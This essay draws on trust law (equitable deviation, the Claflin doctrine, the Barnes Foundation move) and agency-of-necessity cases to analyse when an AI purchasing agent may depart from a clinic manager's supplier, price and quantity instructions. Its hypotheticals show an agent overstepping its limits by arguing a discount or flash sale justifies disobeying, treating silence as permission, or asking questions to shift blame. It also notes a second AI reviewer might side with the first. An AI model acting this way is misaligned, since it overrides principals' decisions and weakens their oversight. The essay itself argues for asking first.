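The Uniform Trust Code of 2000 still required unanticipated circumstances but replaced "defeat or substantially impair" with a much lower threshold. Maine, where the court had turned Porter down, adopted it too. Under section 412 of the Maine Legislature's *Maine Uniform Trust Code*, a court may modify or end a trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, doing so "will further the purposes of the trust". The change must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412* has almost identical wording, as does section 66(1) of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, quoted in Church Law & Tax's *Church Property*.

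Newman (2005), in *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code*, uses a Kansas case, *Estate of Somers*, to show how much new circumstances can matter. The trust began in the late 1950s with about $120,000. It was to pay two grandchildren $100 a month each for life, and the rest would go to a charity after they died. By 1991 the trust was worth about $3.5 million.

The court let the charity have about $3 million immediately and kept $500,000 for the grandchildren. Their payments came to $2,400 a year, so the $500,000 would have lasted over 200 years even without interest. Nobody was worse off in any way the settlor could have cared about. But the original terms were not defeating the trust's purposes, since the grandchildren were getting their money and the charity would eventually get its share. Newman thinks the strict test might have blocked the payment, and that the new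 wording significantly undermines the rule against mere advantage.

In *Porter*, the trustees would have had a better but not certain chance under section 412. They could have argued that nobody in 1912 foresaw the economy of 1941 and that a higher income would further the trust's purpose of supporting Porter. A judge might still have answered that the trust's creator chose safe bonds on the advice of competent lawyers, and that the trustees should start by investing the $42,000.

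Equitable deviation traditionally let courts change administrative terms, which cover how the trustee manages the property. Section 412 also lets them change dispositive terms, which determine who gets what. Newman gives the Code's example of increasing payments to a beneficiary who can no longer earn a living because of illness or injury. According to the notes in *2021 Nebraska Revised Statutes*, a Nebraska court has described the aim as correcting "inopportune details" to serve the settlor's broader purpose.

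Section 412(b) goes further for administrative terms, which a court may change if keeping them would be "impracticable or wasteful" or would impair the trust's administration. The trustee does not have to show that anything unexpected has happened. According to the official comment, this rule has no direct precedent in the common law, but the Illinois Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Marsh v. Reed* (1900). A will limited how long the trustees could lease out property, and the court extended the period so that the income could support the dead man's wife and children. It reasoned that the "stringent rule" against overriding a donor need not apply fully when the question is only how best to manage the property.

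This is sensible because people usually care more about who gets their money than about the length of a lease. But the line between administrative and dispositive terms is not always clear, and a term about management, such as Pulitzer's ban on selling the *World*, can matter a great deal to the person who wrote it.

### Which threshold suits an AI agent?

The Code lowered the threshold for a decision that a judge makes. An AI agent that applied the "further the purposes" test on its own authority would use that lower threshold without a judge deciding. This is a strong reason to prefer the older test, although it also leads to mistakes.

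Suppose the clinic manager tells the AI agent to reserve 50 of the 300 doses for staff when it books Monday's appointments. On Saturday, 40 of the staff get vaccinated elsewhere, and the doses will expire on Monday night. Keeping the reserve doesn't defeat its purpose, because the other ten employees will still get their doses. Under the strict test, the AI agent would let 40 doses expire, worth $1,600 at $40 each, while patients were on a waiting list. Under the looser test, it would release them, as the charity's money was released in *Somers*.

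A strict test could also make an agent wait too long, but courts have avoided this problem. In an earlier case, a will forbade the sale of certain securities unless they stopped producing income. Foley held that the trustees could sell sooner, because securities often lose much of their value before the payments stop. Similarly, an AI agent that sees S miss one shipping deadline after another could conclude on Thursday that the clinic will probably have no vaccine, rather than wait until the refrigerator is empty on Monday.

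The strict test can also permit too much if the agent describes the purpose narrowly. A high price would not defeat the purpose "have stock for Monday", but it would defeat "have cheap stock for Monday". False information is also a danger. A forged email announcing a recall at S would seem to satisfy section 167, and the sender might well be selling vaccine. But the AI agent can check the recall with S, and under the looser test the sender might need only to offer a tempting discount.

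Now suppose S can deliver 300 doses on time at $40, and T offers the same vaccine at $36. Switching would save $1,200. Under section 167 the AI agent should clearly buy from S, because the clinic will have its vaccine on Monday either way. Like the electric company's bonds, T's offer is equally safe and a better deal.

Section 412(a) ought to give the same answer. A manager who bans other suppliers knows that they sometimes charge less, so a lower price is hardly an unanticipated circumstance. But an AI agent could easily argue that the manager did not foresee this particular discount, and that saving $1,200 would further the clinic's work by paying for another 33 doses. Section 412(b) is even easier to abuse because the agent wouldn't have to find anything unanticipated. It could argue that the choice of supplier is an administrative term and that an extra $4 a dose is wasteful. Prices also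 change much more often than products are recalled, so an AI agent with the lower threshold could find a reason to depart from the instruction on a large share of its orders, including many where the instruction was working as the manager intended.

The looser test is much more useful for deciding what to report. Newman notes that the newest Restatement, unlike the Code, requires trustees to ask the court for a change when they know of circumstances that would justify it, and the Nebraska court recognized a similar duty. An AI agent could tell the manager whenever a change would further the purpose, but see a case for departing only when compliance would defeat or substantially impair it. The manager would then hear about the 40 spare doses and T's price without the AI agent having switched suppliers. If the messages became a nuisance, the manager could ask for fewer.

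The recall differs from the discount under either test. Suppose S withdraws its batch on Thursday as unsafe and has no other stock until the following week. Unless the manager had recalls in mind when writing the instruction, this is an unanticipated circumstance, and ordering only from S would leave the clinic with either no vaccine or unsafe vaccine. The AI agent should certainly not order the recalled doses.

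It is less certain that the AI agent needs to buy from T. S might find an unaffected batch, or the manager might be willing to move the vaccination day. If the manager banned other suppliers because T sent a bad batch last year, the concern for safety that rules out S's doses also counts against T's. The agent can make a strong case to the manager for another supplier, as Pulitzer's sons did to Foley, but like them it would still need permission and have to show that the seller it found was a good one.

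## Establishing the purpose and keeping the change small

Whether the recall justifies buying vaccine from someone other than supplier S depends on why the clinic manager named S. The manager didn't say, so the AI agent has to infer the purpose from the evidence it has. If it infers the wrong purpose, it may break the instruction without serving the manager's purpose. Courts have the same problem when they have to infer the purpose of a settlor who has died.

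### What counts as evidence of purpose

To establish a donor's purpose, courts start with the document. Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia doctor, set up a foundation in 1922 to hold his collection of modern paintings. Its bylaws list its objects, beginning with "the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts". How the parts of a document fit together also matters. Goldman, in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*, points out that if running the trust ever became impossible, its property would go to support an existing institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs. So Barnes had at least considered that his paintings might end up in the city.

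Letters and circumstances can show what a term was for. Barnes ordered his gallery to close every July and August, and in 1998 the trustees asked a court to let them open it. They had a 1946 letter in which Barnes complained that he had spent $30,000 on air conditioning and still could not keep out the summer heat and moisture. A new climate control system had since fixed this. Judge Stanley Ott, of the Pennsylvania court that supervised the trust, allowed the summer opening because Barnes would have welcomed the technology. The trustees would have had a harder time without the letter, because Barnes disliked casual visitors and someone could reasonably have guessed that he closed in summer to keep out tourists.

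When direct evidence runs out, the court has to estimate the settlor's probable intention, as *Curtiss v. Brown* required. This is partly guesswork, so what the settlor did is valuable evidence. Barnes, for example, almost never lent a painting.

### When the limit is the purpose

Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert a third of what remained of his personal estate, in trust. The trustees had to pay Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he turned 25.

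He had a respectable argument, since the delay protected no other beneficiary. English courts would have ordered the trustees to pay, because they considered it inconsistent with ownership to keep property from an adult who owns it outright.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court refused because, as Field's opinion in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889) put it, "nothing has happened which the testator did not anticipate". Claflin had known that his son would reach 21, and had decided what should happen then. The court conceded that Adelbert could sell his interest and that his creditors could reach it, but a father who had not imposed every possible restriction was still entitled to the ones he had imposed. The delay also did some good, because Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while the trustees held it.

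American lawyers call the resulting rule the *Claflin* doctrine. Beneficiaries cannot end or change a trust, even if they all agree, when doing so would defeat a material purpose, meaning one important enough to the settlor to outweigh their agreement. The doctrine does not preserve every limit a settlor sets. In *Sears v. Choate*, the same court had earlier ended a trust because one man came to own the whole fund in a way the settlor had apparently never contemplated, and the court saw no reason to keep it from him.

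*Claflin* suggests that an AI agent should check whether a limit is a means to the goal or part of the goal. Barnes closed the gallery in summer to protect the paintings, so once they were safe, the closure achieved nothing. Claflin did not want his son Adelbert to have all the money while he was young. Paying Adelbert early could not have served that goal, however sensible he had become.

One way to apply the test is to ask whether the principal would still object if they got the desired result without the limit. Suppose the manager banned other suppliers because of T's bad batch. The manager would probably be content with safe vaccine from a reputable third company. But if the clinic has promised to buy only from S until June, buying even perfect vaccine from another company would break the promise.

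The agent often won't know whether a limit is only a means to the principal's purpose. In *Young v. Snow* (1897), which followed *Claflin*, the court considered it "immaterial" what purpose the testator had for his restrictions, since he had the right to impose them. An AI agent should take roughly the same view of a limit it cannot explain. It needs evidence that the limit is only a means before it can argue that the limit no longer works.

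### How broadly to state the purpose

The manager's purpose could be any of these:

- to have 300 doses from S by Friday
- to have 300 safe doses for Monday
- to vaccinate the clinic's patients
- to improve public health

On the narrowest description, buying from anyone else defeats the purpose. On the broadest, the agent could spend the money on leaflets about smoking. All four descriptions are true, so the agent needs a way to choose among them.

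Barnes's bylaws have the same problem within a single sentence. It first mentions education and the fine arts, then states that "for this purpose" the foundation would maintain a gallery in the township of Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, along with an arboretum. Trustees who later wanted to move the gallery to Philadelphia took the purpose from the first half, which made the location a detail. Their opponents could point to the second half, which names Lower Merion.

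The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, in its comments on section 381, the rule for charities, allows a court to let a charity sell its land and rebuild elsewhere even if the donor forbade it, unless keeping the institution on that land was "an essential part" of the donor's purpose. This doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about whether the location was essential.

A reasonable rule for an AI agent is to broaden the purpose only as far as the obstacle requires. The recall has made it impossible to get 300 doses from S by Friday, but the agent can still get 300 safe doses for Monday, so it has no reason to consider a purpose as broad as public health. This rule won't always give a single answer. "Buy 300 doses from S when it has stock again" is about as close to the manager's words, but would mean waiting. The agent can choose between that and getting safe doses for Monday only because it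 knows about the vaccination day.

### The Barnes Foundation moves

Barnes ran his foundation as a school. People who wrote asking to see the paintings often got a printed card informing them that the foundation was not a public gallery. When he died in a car accident in 1951, he owned 181 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes, and he had written terms meant to keep everything as it was. The paintings had to remain "in exactly the places they are" when he and his wife died. The trustees could not add to the collection or build on the property. He also banned society functions in the foundation's buildings, including tea parties, dinners and dances.

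The endowment was about $10 million when he died, but he had restricted how the trustees could invest it. In the 1990s a court-approved world tour of some of the paintings raised about $16 million. The foundation renovated the gallery and then ran down its reserves in lawsuits with its neighbours and the township. By 2002 the trustees were warning of bankruptcy.

Three Philadelphia charities (the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and the Annenberg Foundation) offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved to Philadelphia and the board grew from five members to fifteen.

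In January 2004 Ott approved the larger board but not the move. The trustees had not clearly shown that moving was necessary, and he wanted evidence that it was "the least drastic deviation that will stabilize The Foundation's future". *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* (Pawling, 2004) quotes his remark that the trustees had presented Philadelphia as "the only lifeboat in the sea". Ott also noted that the charities making the offer were paying the foundation's legal bills.

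Ott told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling Ker-Feal, the foundation's 137-acre country estate, and art that was not on display. Lawyers for three art students who opposed the move also suggested measures such as higher ticket prices, more parking and a better shuttle bus. Museums generally consider it unethical to sell art to cover running costs, but Ott wrote that this objection might "have to yield to the donor's expressed wishes". He also asked for a business plan for the new gallery.

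After six more days of hearings, Ott allowed the move in December 2004. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004), he found asset sales would not halt the foundation's "downward financial spiral". The new building would recreate the old galleries, while the arboretum stayed in Lower Merion. The trustees did not ask to change the "exactly the places" clause. They and the court took it to mean the paintings' positions relative to one another, which could be preserved in a new building.

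Ott was not very confident about the plan. He called the fund-raising goals a serious concern and added that, given the foundation's earlier promises never to move the gallery, "nothing could surprise us".

### Nobody to argue for the restrictions

Only trustees, the state's Attorney General and people with a special interest in a charitable trust have standing to take part in a case about it. The trustees wanted the move, and the Attorney General, whose job was to test their request, announced full support before the hearings began. Ott complained that the office "merely sat as second chair to counsel for The Foundation", and called this an abdication of its responsibility. The students could take part only as friends of the court, without a right to appeal. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million.

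The imbalance mattered because the figures were open to dispute. A critic in Broad Street Review took up the students' argument that the real deficit was at most half what the foundation claimed, so an endowment of $20–25 million would have been enough. The critic argued that the foundation could have raised that amount by selling assets that Barnes's terms did not protect.

No higher court examined the decision's merits. According to a summary of the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *In re Barnes Foundation* (2013), the state's Supreme Court threw out the only appeal in 2005, and later challengers lacked standing. Some of those challengers had new information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008) reports that in 2002 the state had budgeted $100 million for a Barnes building in Philadelphia, while the foundation was telling the court that it was still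 trying to stay where it was. The county had also offered $50 million in 2007 to buy the property and lease it back.

Each fact is less damning than it looks. The Art Law Blog's *Barnes Friends Lose* (2011) quotes a later ruling in which Ott wrote that he could not have redirected the state's money to the old gallery anyway. A critic of the move conceded in ArtsJournal (2008) that the county's offer was closer to a loan than a purchase. But it would have been better if someone had argued these points before the decision.

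Goldman's more basic objection is that the donors created much of the necessity themselves. If they had offered the money without conditions, the trustees would probably never have asked to move, and a court would almost certainly have refused if they had asked. An AI agent could face a similar situation on a smaller scale. After a recall, T might offer its last 300 doses only to buyers who sign a two-year contract. The clinic would need vaccine because of the recall, but it would need the contract only because T demanded it.

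Bernard Watson, who chaired the foundation's board, made a serious case for the ruling in *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* (2005), a letter in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He argued that Barnes's own restrictions had caused the shortage of money. The endowment had missed decades of growth in share prices, and the ban on social events had made it hard to attract donors. With visitors capped at 1,200 a week, even a $10 ticket would cover only about 12% of a bare-bones budget. The foundation had also searched for years without finding large gifts that would let it stay.

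Watson also had evidence about Barnes's purpose. In a 1923 letter to his lawyer, Barnes wrote that he wanted the gallery to become public after his death. And although he was specific enough to ban tea parties, he never expressly banned moving the gallery.

Goldman lived about an eighth of a mile from the proposed site and looked forward to visiting, but still concluded that Barnes would have resisted. Barnes had spent years feuding with Philadelphia's elite and refusing to lend to its art museum. On balance, Ott had good grounds for finding that something had to change, but weaker grounds for finding that Barnes would have chosen this change. Because the hearing was one-sided, it is hard to know whether a smaller change would have worked.

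Some developers might supply the missing opponent by having a second AI model argue for the instruction. That could help, but a second model with the same training might share the first one's inclinations and support its case, much like the Attorney General. Ott's demand for valuations and a business plan is probably easier to copy. Developers could require an AI agent to list the alternatives it rejected, with prices and delivery dates, before it departs from an instruction.

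### The smallest change that works

Even when a court accepts that it must depart from a term, it is supposed to stay as close as practicable to the original terms, because the new circumstances usually undermine only some of them. The rest are still good evidence of what the settlor wanted.

This often leads to a compromise. When the Barnes trustees asked in the 1990s to raise the ticket price from $1 to $10 and open six days a week, the court allowed $5 and one extra day. In *Hermann*, another Pennsylvania case, a man had left his house as a free public museum for his art. When the house fell into disrepair, a court let the trustees sell it and move the art to a library. A lower court later agreed to end the museum trust, partly because the public ignored the collection. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision because there was enough money for a new building and judges should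 not assess the quality of the art.

It is not always obvious which change is smallest. Howard Cyr, a lawyer for the students, thought selling a few stored works was a far lesser evil than moving the gallery. Ralph Wellington, for the trustees, thought selling art was the more severe departure. They were comparing different kinds of loss, and counting the clauses each option breaks can't settle the dispute. The answer should depend on how much the settlor cared about each term. Barnes hung his paintings in deliberate groups as a teaching method, so breaking up the groups would have been a large change even if every painting had stayed in Lower Merion.

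It also matters whether anyone can undo the change. In 2023 the court let the foundation lend paintings, which Barnes's terms had prevented. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023), at most 20 can be away at once, generally at most two from any room, and normally for at most 12 months in any 24. If the loans prove a mistake, the foundation can stop making them, but it could hardly move the whole gallery back to Lower Merion.

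But small changes add up. WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings* counts at least 20 trips to court since 1951 to alter Barnes's terms, each starting from the terms the last one had left. An AI agent that gets permission to use T once should go back to S for the next order. Otherwise the exception becomes the new instruction without anyone deciding that it should.

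### When the purpose itself has failed

Equitable deviation changes the means but keeps the purpose. Charities also have a doctrine for when the purpose itself fails, called cy pres (from the French for "as near as possible"). *Beyond Donor Intent* lists the three traditional requirements: the purpose must be charitable, it must have become impossible or impracticable, and the donor must have had a general charitable intent rather than an interest in one specific project.

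Francis Jackson left money to build public opposition to slavery in the United States. Slavery ended four years after he died, and some of his relatives tried to recover the money. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court instead redirected it to the education and support of people freed from slavery.

By contrast, the Georgia courts refused to apply cy pres to Senator Augustus Bacon's gift. In 1911 he left land in Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people only, and the US Supreme Court later ruled that the park could not continue on that basis. The Georgia courts would not open it to everyone because they held that segregation was an inseparable part of Bacon's plan, so the trust failed and the land went to his heirs. As in *Claflin*, the limit was part of the goal, but Bacon's goal had no lawful version left once the racial restriction was struck down.

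Cy pres does not let a charity switch to a new purpose just because it thinks that purpose is better. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* notes that a charity may be unable to switch even if the new purpose would be more efficient or benefit the public more. The Barnes trustees invoked cy pres as well as deviation, but Goldman thinks cy pres could not apply because the foundation was short of money but had not failed.

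An AI agent should have no power to choose a new purpose for its principal. If the clinic cancels its vaccination day, the agent should leave the $12,000 unspent, even if it can think of a similar use, such as flu vaccine for the autumn. Courts choose new purposes for donors who can no longer choose for themselves, but the manager still can.

### What the AI agent may buy after the recall

Suppose the manager hears about the recall on Thursday, replies "OK, get it elsewhere" and boards a long flight. The manager has lifted the ban on other suppliers but hasn't mentioned the other limits, so the AI agent should assume they still apply unless the recall has undermined them too.

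T has 300 doses at $38, for delivery on Saturday. A third supplier, U, has the same vaccine at $39.50 and can deliver on Friday. T is $450 cheaper for the full order, but the agent should buy from U. U's offer meets the price cap and the deadline on any reading, while T's misses the deadline if "by Friday" meant delivery. If the manager banned T because of its bad batch last year, buying from U also avoids that problem.

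The price cap still applies because the recall has nothing to do with how much the clinic is willing to pay. If the cheapest vaccine anywhere costs $43 a dose, 300 doses would cost $12,900, which is $900 more than the original order allowed. The agent could buy 279 doses for $11,997 and stay within the original total, but every dose would still be over the cap. The agent's permission to change supplier doesn't cover either purchase.

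If only T has vaccine, the deadline is easier to relax than the cap. The manager set the Friday deadline so that the clinic would have stock on Monday, and doses that arrive on Saturday achieve that. The agent therefore has good reason to think the deadline was only a means to that end, but it doesn't have good reason to think so about the cap.

The agent may buy at most 300 doses elsewhere, even if U offers a discount on 500. If S finds 120 doses from an unaffected batch and can deliver them on time, the limit falls to 180, because the agent has reason to use another supplier only for the doses S can't provide. The limit would instead fall from 300 to 220 if the clinic sees only patients with appointments, 220 people have booked for Monday and bookings have closed. The other 80 doses could then wait for S to restock. Without clear records showing that fewer doses are needed, the agent should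 keep to 300, because that was the manager's estimate of what the day required.

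## Asking first, and acting in an emergency

By Thursday afternoon the clinic's AI agent may have a very good case for buying vaccine elsewhere. It has confirmed the recall with supplier S and found an old email suggesting that the manager banned other suppliers only because of a bad batch. But a good case for departing from an instruction doesn't give the agent authority to do so. Pulitzer's sons had to persuade Surrogate Foley before they could sell the *World*, and he might have disagreed.

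### Three clauses from Indiana

Most statutes on equitable deviation explain when a court may change a trust's terms. The Indiana Code's *Power to Direct a Deviation From the Terms of the Trust* (2023), which dates from 1971, also covers what trustees must do before they go to court and when they can act without going.

Clause (a) leaves the decision to the court. A trustee or beneficiary petitions the court, which "shall direct or permit" a departure if the facts meet the traditional test for equitable deviation. The clause states that test in almost the same words as section 167(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, which *In Re Harrell* quotes. The word "shall" leaves the judge little choice once the trustee has proved the facts, but the judge decides whether the trustee has proved them.

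As an exception, clause (b) lets a trustee depart without permission if he has no opportunity to apply to the court first and there is an emergency, or he reasonably believes there is one. A trustee with a real emergency on Tuesday must still wait for Wednesday's hearing if the property will last until then. The clause also refers back to clause (a), so the departure must still meet the same test, and the emergency only excuses the trustee from asking first.

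The opportunity to apply should presumably include any chance the trustee had before things became urgent. A trustee who learns in March that a roof is failing, and does nothing until it starts to collapse in June, had three months to apply to the court. Similarly, an AI agent that sees S miss a shipping deadline on Wednesday should not be able to keep quiet until Friday afternoon and then claim there is no time to ask.

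Under clause (c), if a trustee knows or should know that obeying the trust's terms will defeat or substantially impair its purposes, he is liable for any loss that results from his failure to apply to the court. If the AI agent were a trustee in Indiana, it could not safely place a useless order with S, say nothing, and cite the instruction as its defense on Monday.

Section 66(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts contains a similar duty. Streisand's *I'm Not Saying I'd Make a Better CEO; That's Unsaid*, an article about trusts that hold family businesses, quotes the section and two of its illustrations. In one, a trust requires the trustee to keep a modest apartment complex that the settlor used to run, but it becomes clear that nobody can run the complex efficiently and that it will keep hurting the trust's performance. A court may authorize a sale, and the trustee has a duty to ask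 for that authority.

That duty arises sooner than Indiana's in one respect. Under section 66 a court can approve a change that would merely further the trust's purposes, and one disappointing building does not necessarily mean that a trust is failing in its purpose. But the duty applies only to administrative terms, and only if the trustee knows or should know that the circumstances could cause substantial harm. Indiana's duty has neither limit. Both rules require the trustee to raise the problem, and to do so before selling the apartments unless Indiana's emergency clause applies.

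### When an agent may act without asking

Agency law has an emergency rule, which American lawyers associate with section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency. According to Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, an agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal if unforeseen circumstances arise and it is impracticable to find out what the principal would want. This gives agents some authority they wouldn't ordinarily have, but only to prevent a loss, so an agent who sees an unexpected chance to make the principal money still has to ask.

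In the Missouri case *Bartlett v. Sparkman* (1888), a man with a sick wife sent someone to fetch Dr. McCowen. The messenger could not get McCowen, and had to choose between riding fourteen miles back for new instructions and finding another doctor. The court held that the emergency justified finding another doctor, because the purpose of the errand was to get the patient a doctor.

The clinic's AI agent is in a similar position after the recall, but its instruction is more restrictive. The clinic manager named S and added "use no other supplier", whereas the husband named a doctor and, as far as the court's reasoning shows, did not forbid any others.

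Some states have statutes on when an agent may disobey instructions. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions*, enacted in 1872, lets an agent disobey when doing so is "clearly for the interest of his principal" and there is no time to communicate with the principal. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) is nearly identical, and both correspond to a section of the Field Civil Code, a draft code from New York.

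These statutes look broader than the textbook rule because they don't mention unforeseen events or losses. Suppose supplier T offers the clinic's vaccine at $20 a dose for the next ten minutes, while S can deliver on time at $40. The textbook rule doesn't allow the AI agent to accept, because ignoring the offer does no harm. Under the California wording, the agent could argue that saving $6,000 is clearly in the clinic's interest and that there isn't time to ask. A court might answer that the agent can't be clear about the clinic's interest without knowing why the manager banned T. Still, a developer writing an AI agent's instructions would be much safer requiring a substantial loss than copying the statute's wording, which would invite the agent to treat every flash sale as permission to disobey.

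An agent may also depart from a price limit in an emergency. Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority Part 5*, from an old treatise on contracts, gives the example of an agent told to sell goods at a particular price. The agent may sell for less if the goods are perishable and selling them is the only way to avoid a greater loss.

### Tomatoes, furs and wheat

English law reaches similar results through the doctrine of agency of necessity, which grew out of problems ships' captains faced in foreign ports. Because the doctrine can bind people to contracts they never agreed to, judges have kept it narrow. Vollans, in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, quotes a Victorian judge's warning that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

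In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company agreed to carry tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London, by ship to Weymouth and then by train. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* recounts that bad weather held up the ship for three days and a strike then delayed the unloading. Some of the tomatoes began to spoil. The company sold them locally without asking the owner.

The company had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner when the ship reached Weymouth. It may well have been right that the tomatoes would not survive the trip to London by rail. But the owner might have sent a lorry, or known a better buyer.

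In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), the First World War had cut off a fur buyer in Romania from the London dealers holding his furs. The dealers sold the furs while prices were rising. When he asked for them after the war, the dealers claimed to have acted as his agents of necessity. Unlike the railway company, they could not have reached their principal. But furs keep for years in cold storage, and the buyer was content to wait while they gained value. The court found no necessity and also found that the dealers had not acted in good faith. An agent must act "bona fide in the interests of his principal", according to a summary of *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd*.

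The third case concerns the *Winson*, a ship carrying wheat to India for the state-owned Food Corporation of India. According to the House of Lords' *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the ship ran aground on a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Professional salvors, who rescue ships and cargo, took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila. The wheat would have spoiled quickly in the open, so they stored some in a warehouse and the rest aboard another vessel. The Food Corporation knew about this, but for over two months it neither asked for its wheat nor told the salvors what to do with it. It then refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs.

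The salvors won. *Rethinking Unjust Enrichment, Bailment and Necessity* (2011) quotes Lord Diplock's conclusion that they could charge the owner for "the expenses reasonably incurred" in preserving the wheat. The salvors had looked after the wheat and let the owner decide what to do with it, whereas the railway company sold the tomatoes and the dealers sold the furs.

In 1990 the English Court of Appeal set out the conditions for agency of necessity in a case about another ship, the *Choko Star*. Her master, or captain, had run aground in an Argentine river with a cargo of soya beans and sunflower seeds, and signed a salvage contract on behalf of the cargo's owners without consulting them. In the Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), Lord Justice Slade listed four conditions, all of which the master had to meet to bind the owners:

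- It was necessary to take salvage assistance.
- It was not reasonably practicable to communicate with the cargo owners or get their instructions.
- The master or shipowner acted in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
- It was reasonable to enter into the particular contract.

The railway company in *Springer* could have got instructions, and the dealers in *Prager* had no need to sell. *Australasian Steam Navigation Co v Morse* (1872) describes necessity as the course that a wise and prudent man would judge best for the owner in the emergency, so an act can be necessary even if there was an alternative. But there has to be an emergency, or the test would let anyone holding another person's goods sell them whenever a sale made business sense.

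The *Choko Star* also shows why a reasonable decision is not enough if the agent could have asked. The cargo owners complained that the master had hired European salvors, who had no men or equipment in Argentina, when local tugs might have done the job. Lord Justice Parker imagined owners who could have been reached and who knew of experienced local salvors, unknown to the master, who would work on good terms. He did not believe such owners would have agreed in advance to accept any reasonable contract the master signed.

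The salvors objected that a rescuer cannot stop to check whether the captain has telephoned everyone who owns beans on board. Parker replied that the owners would often be impossible to consult in time, and that the captain would then have the authority he needed. He acknowledged that a wider rule might be preferable, such as the one in the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, which Britain has since adopted. The decision therefore no longer governs salvage contracts there, but the four conditions still usefully summarize when one person can commit another without asking.

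### A settlor cannot answer, but a manager can

Judge Ott could not ask Albert Barnes about moving his gallery to Philadelphia because Barnes was dead, but the clinic manager could settle a similar question in ten seconds with a text message.

The manager's answer is also better than a court's, because it doesn't depend on the agent's case for departing. The manager can switch to T to save $4 a dose, or for no reason at all, and can refuse even an excellent argument for switching. If the agent can find out what the manager wants, it doesn't have to work out whether the circumstances were unanticipated or which purpose was dominant.

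This makes trust law a risky model for an AI agent that is considering acting alone. The tests in *Porter* and *Pulitzer* exist largely because the settlor could not answer, or had given up the power to change the terms. An AI agent could pass all of them and still be wrong to act, because its principal was available and it didn't ask. The same reasoning appears in the old shipping cases. In a passage the Court of Appeal quoted from *The Hamburg* (1863), Lord Kingsdown explained that a captain has authority to act as the cargo owner's agent only because the owner cannot express a wish. If the owner can give orders, "the necessity which creates it does not arise."

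Better communication therefore reduces an agent's emergency authority. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), judges blamed a captain in Sweden for not contacting cargo owners in England before he borrowed against their goods, because the repairs took long enough for him to write and get a reply. A captain with a satellite phone would have much less excuse for not asking. Vollans thinks the courts' narrow idea of necessity limits the doctrine more than mobile phones and email do. *Prager* supports this view, because the dealers lost even though a war had cut off the post.

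Whether an AI agent should ask first depends on how quickly its principal is likely to answer, not on how quickly the agent can send the question. Lord Kingsdown asked whether it was "rational to expect" an answer within a time that suited the circumstances. An agent can work through hundreds of steps while its principal eats lunch, so any human reply will seem slow by comparison. But if the order isn't due until Friday, a three-hour wait on Thursday morning does the clinic no harm. Developers should make sure that the agent judges delay by the task's deadline, not by its own speed.

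Another reason for caution is the risk to the other party to the deal. Vollans points out that a seller usually cannot tell whether an agent of necessity had no way to get instructions, and can't rely on the agent's own word. T would have the same problem with an AI agent that claimed emergency authority to spend the clinic's money. If the clinic later disowned the order, T might have shipped 300 doses without a contract.

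### Too many questions, and no answer

An agent that asks about everything avoids unauthorized departures but saves its principal little work. A manager who has to approve the box size, the courier and the delivery window might as well place the order. After the tenth request, the manager may also start approving them without reading, and the approvals will no longer be good evidence of what the manager wants. Computer scientists have built formal models of this trade-off between the burden of answering questions and the risk of mistakes.

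Courts also limit which questions trustees can bring to them. The law firm McDermott's *Trustees Momentous Decisions in the US, England & Offshore* reports that American trustees traditionally cannot get a court's instructions unless there is reasonable doubt about their powers or duties. Offshore courts, which trustees of very large family fortunes often use, check that a decision is truly momentous before they review it. Even so, such applications seem to have become common in some offshore jurisdictions because trustees want protection from later claims. An AI agent might similarly ask questions mainly to shift the blame to the manager. It should ask when the answer could change what it does and a mistake would matter, and otherwise get on with the job.

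Sometimes the agent asks a good question and gets no answer. The manager may be in a meeting, or may have read the message and put off thinking about it. In *The Winson*, the Food Corporation knew where its wheat was but gave no instructions. Lord Diplock held that this failure was enough to let the salvors recover the cost of looking after the wheat. But he thought the warehouse might have needed more to sue the Food Corporation directly, because it would have had to show that the salvors had authority to make a contract on the owner's behalf.

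Silence after a message is therefore a fairly good reason to keep the goods safe, but a poor reason to commit the principal to something new. If an AI agent writes "I'll buy from T at 5 p.m. unless you object" and the manager hasn't replied by then, the agent still doesn't have permission to buy. Otherwise it could authorize itself to do anything by asking when the manager was unlikely to reply. But if the manager had agreed beforehand to treat silence as approval for small purchases, that agreement would give the agent authority to make one when the manager didn't reply.

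### Stopping, asking or holding

Stopping is right when the next step would do harm, such as paying for recalled vaccine. In other cases, stopping is less safe than it looks. The clinic needs vaccine by Monday, and an agent that stops on Thursday without telling anyone wastes most of the time a person would have had to fix the problem. If the agent has to stop, it should at least tell the manager.

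Asking is better when a reply can arrive in time. A busy person should be able to answer the message with one word, as in "S has recalled its batch. T has 300 doses at $38 for Saturday delivery. May I buy them?" The message should also mention anything that counts against the purchase, such as last year's bad batch, because otherwise the manager may quickly say yes and later regret it.

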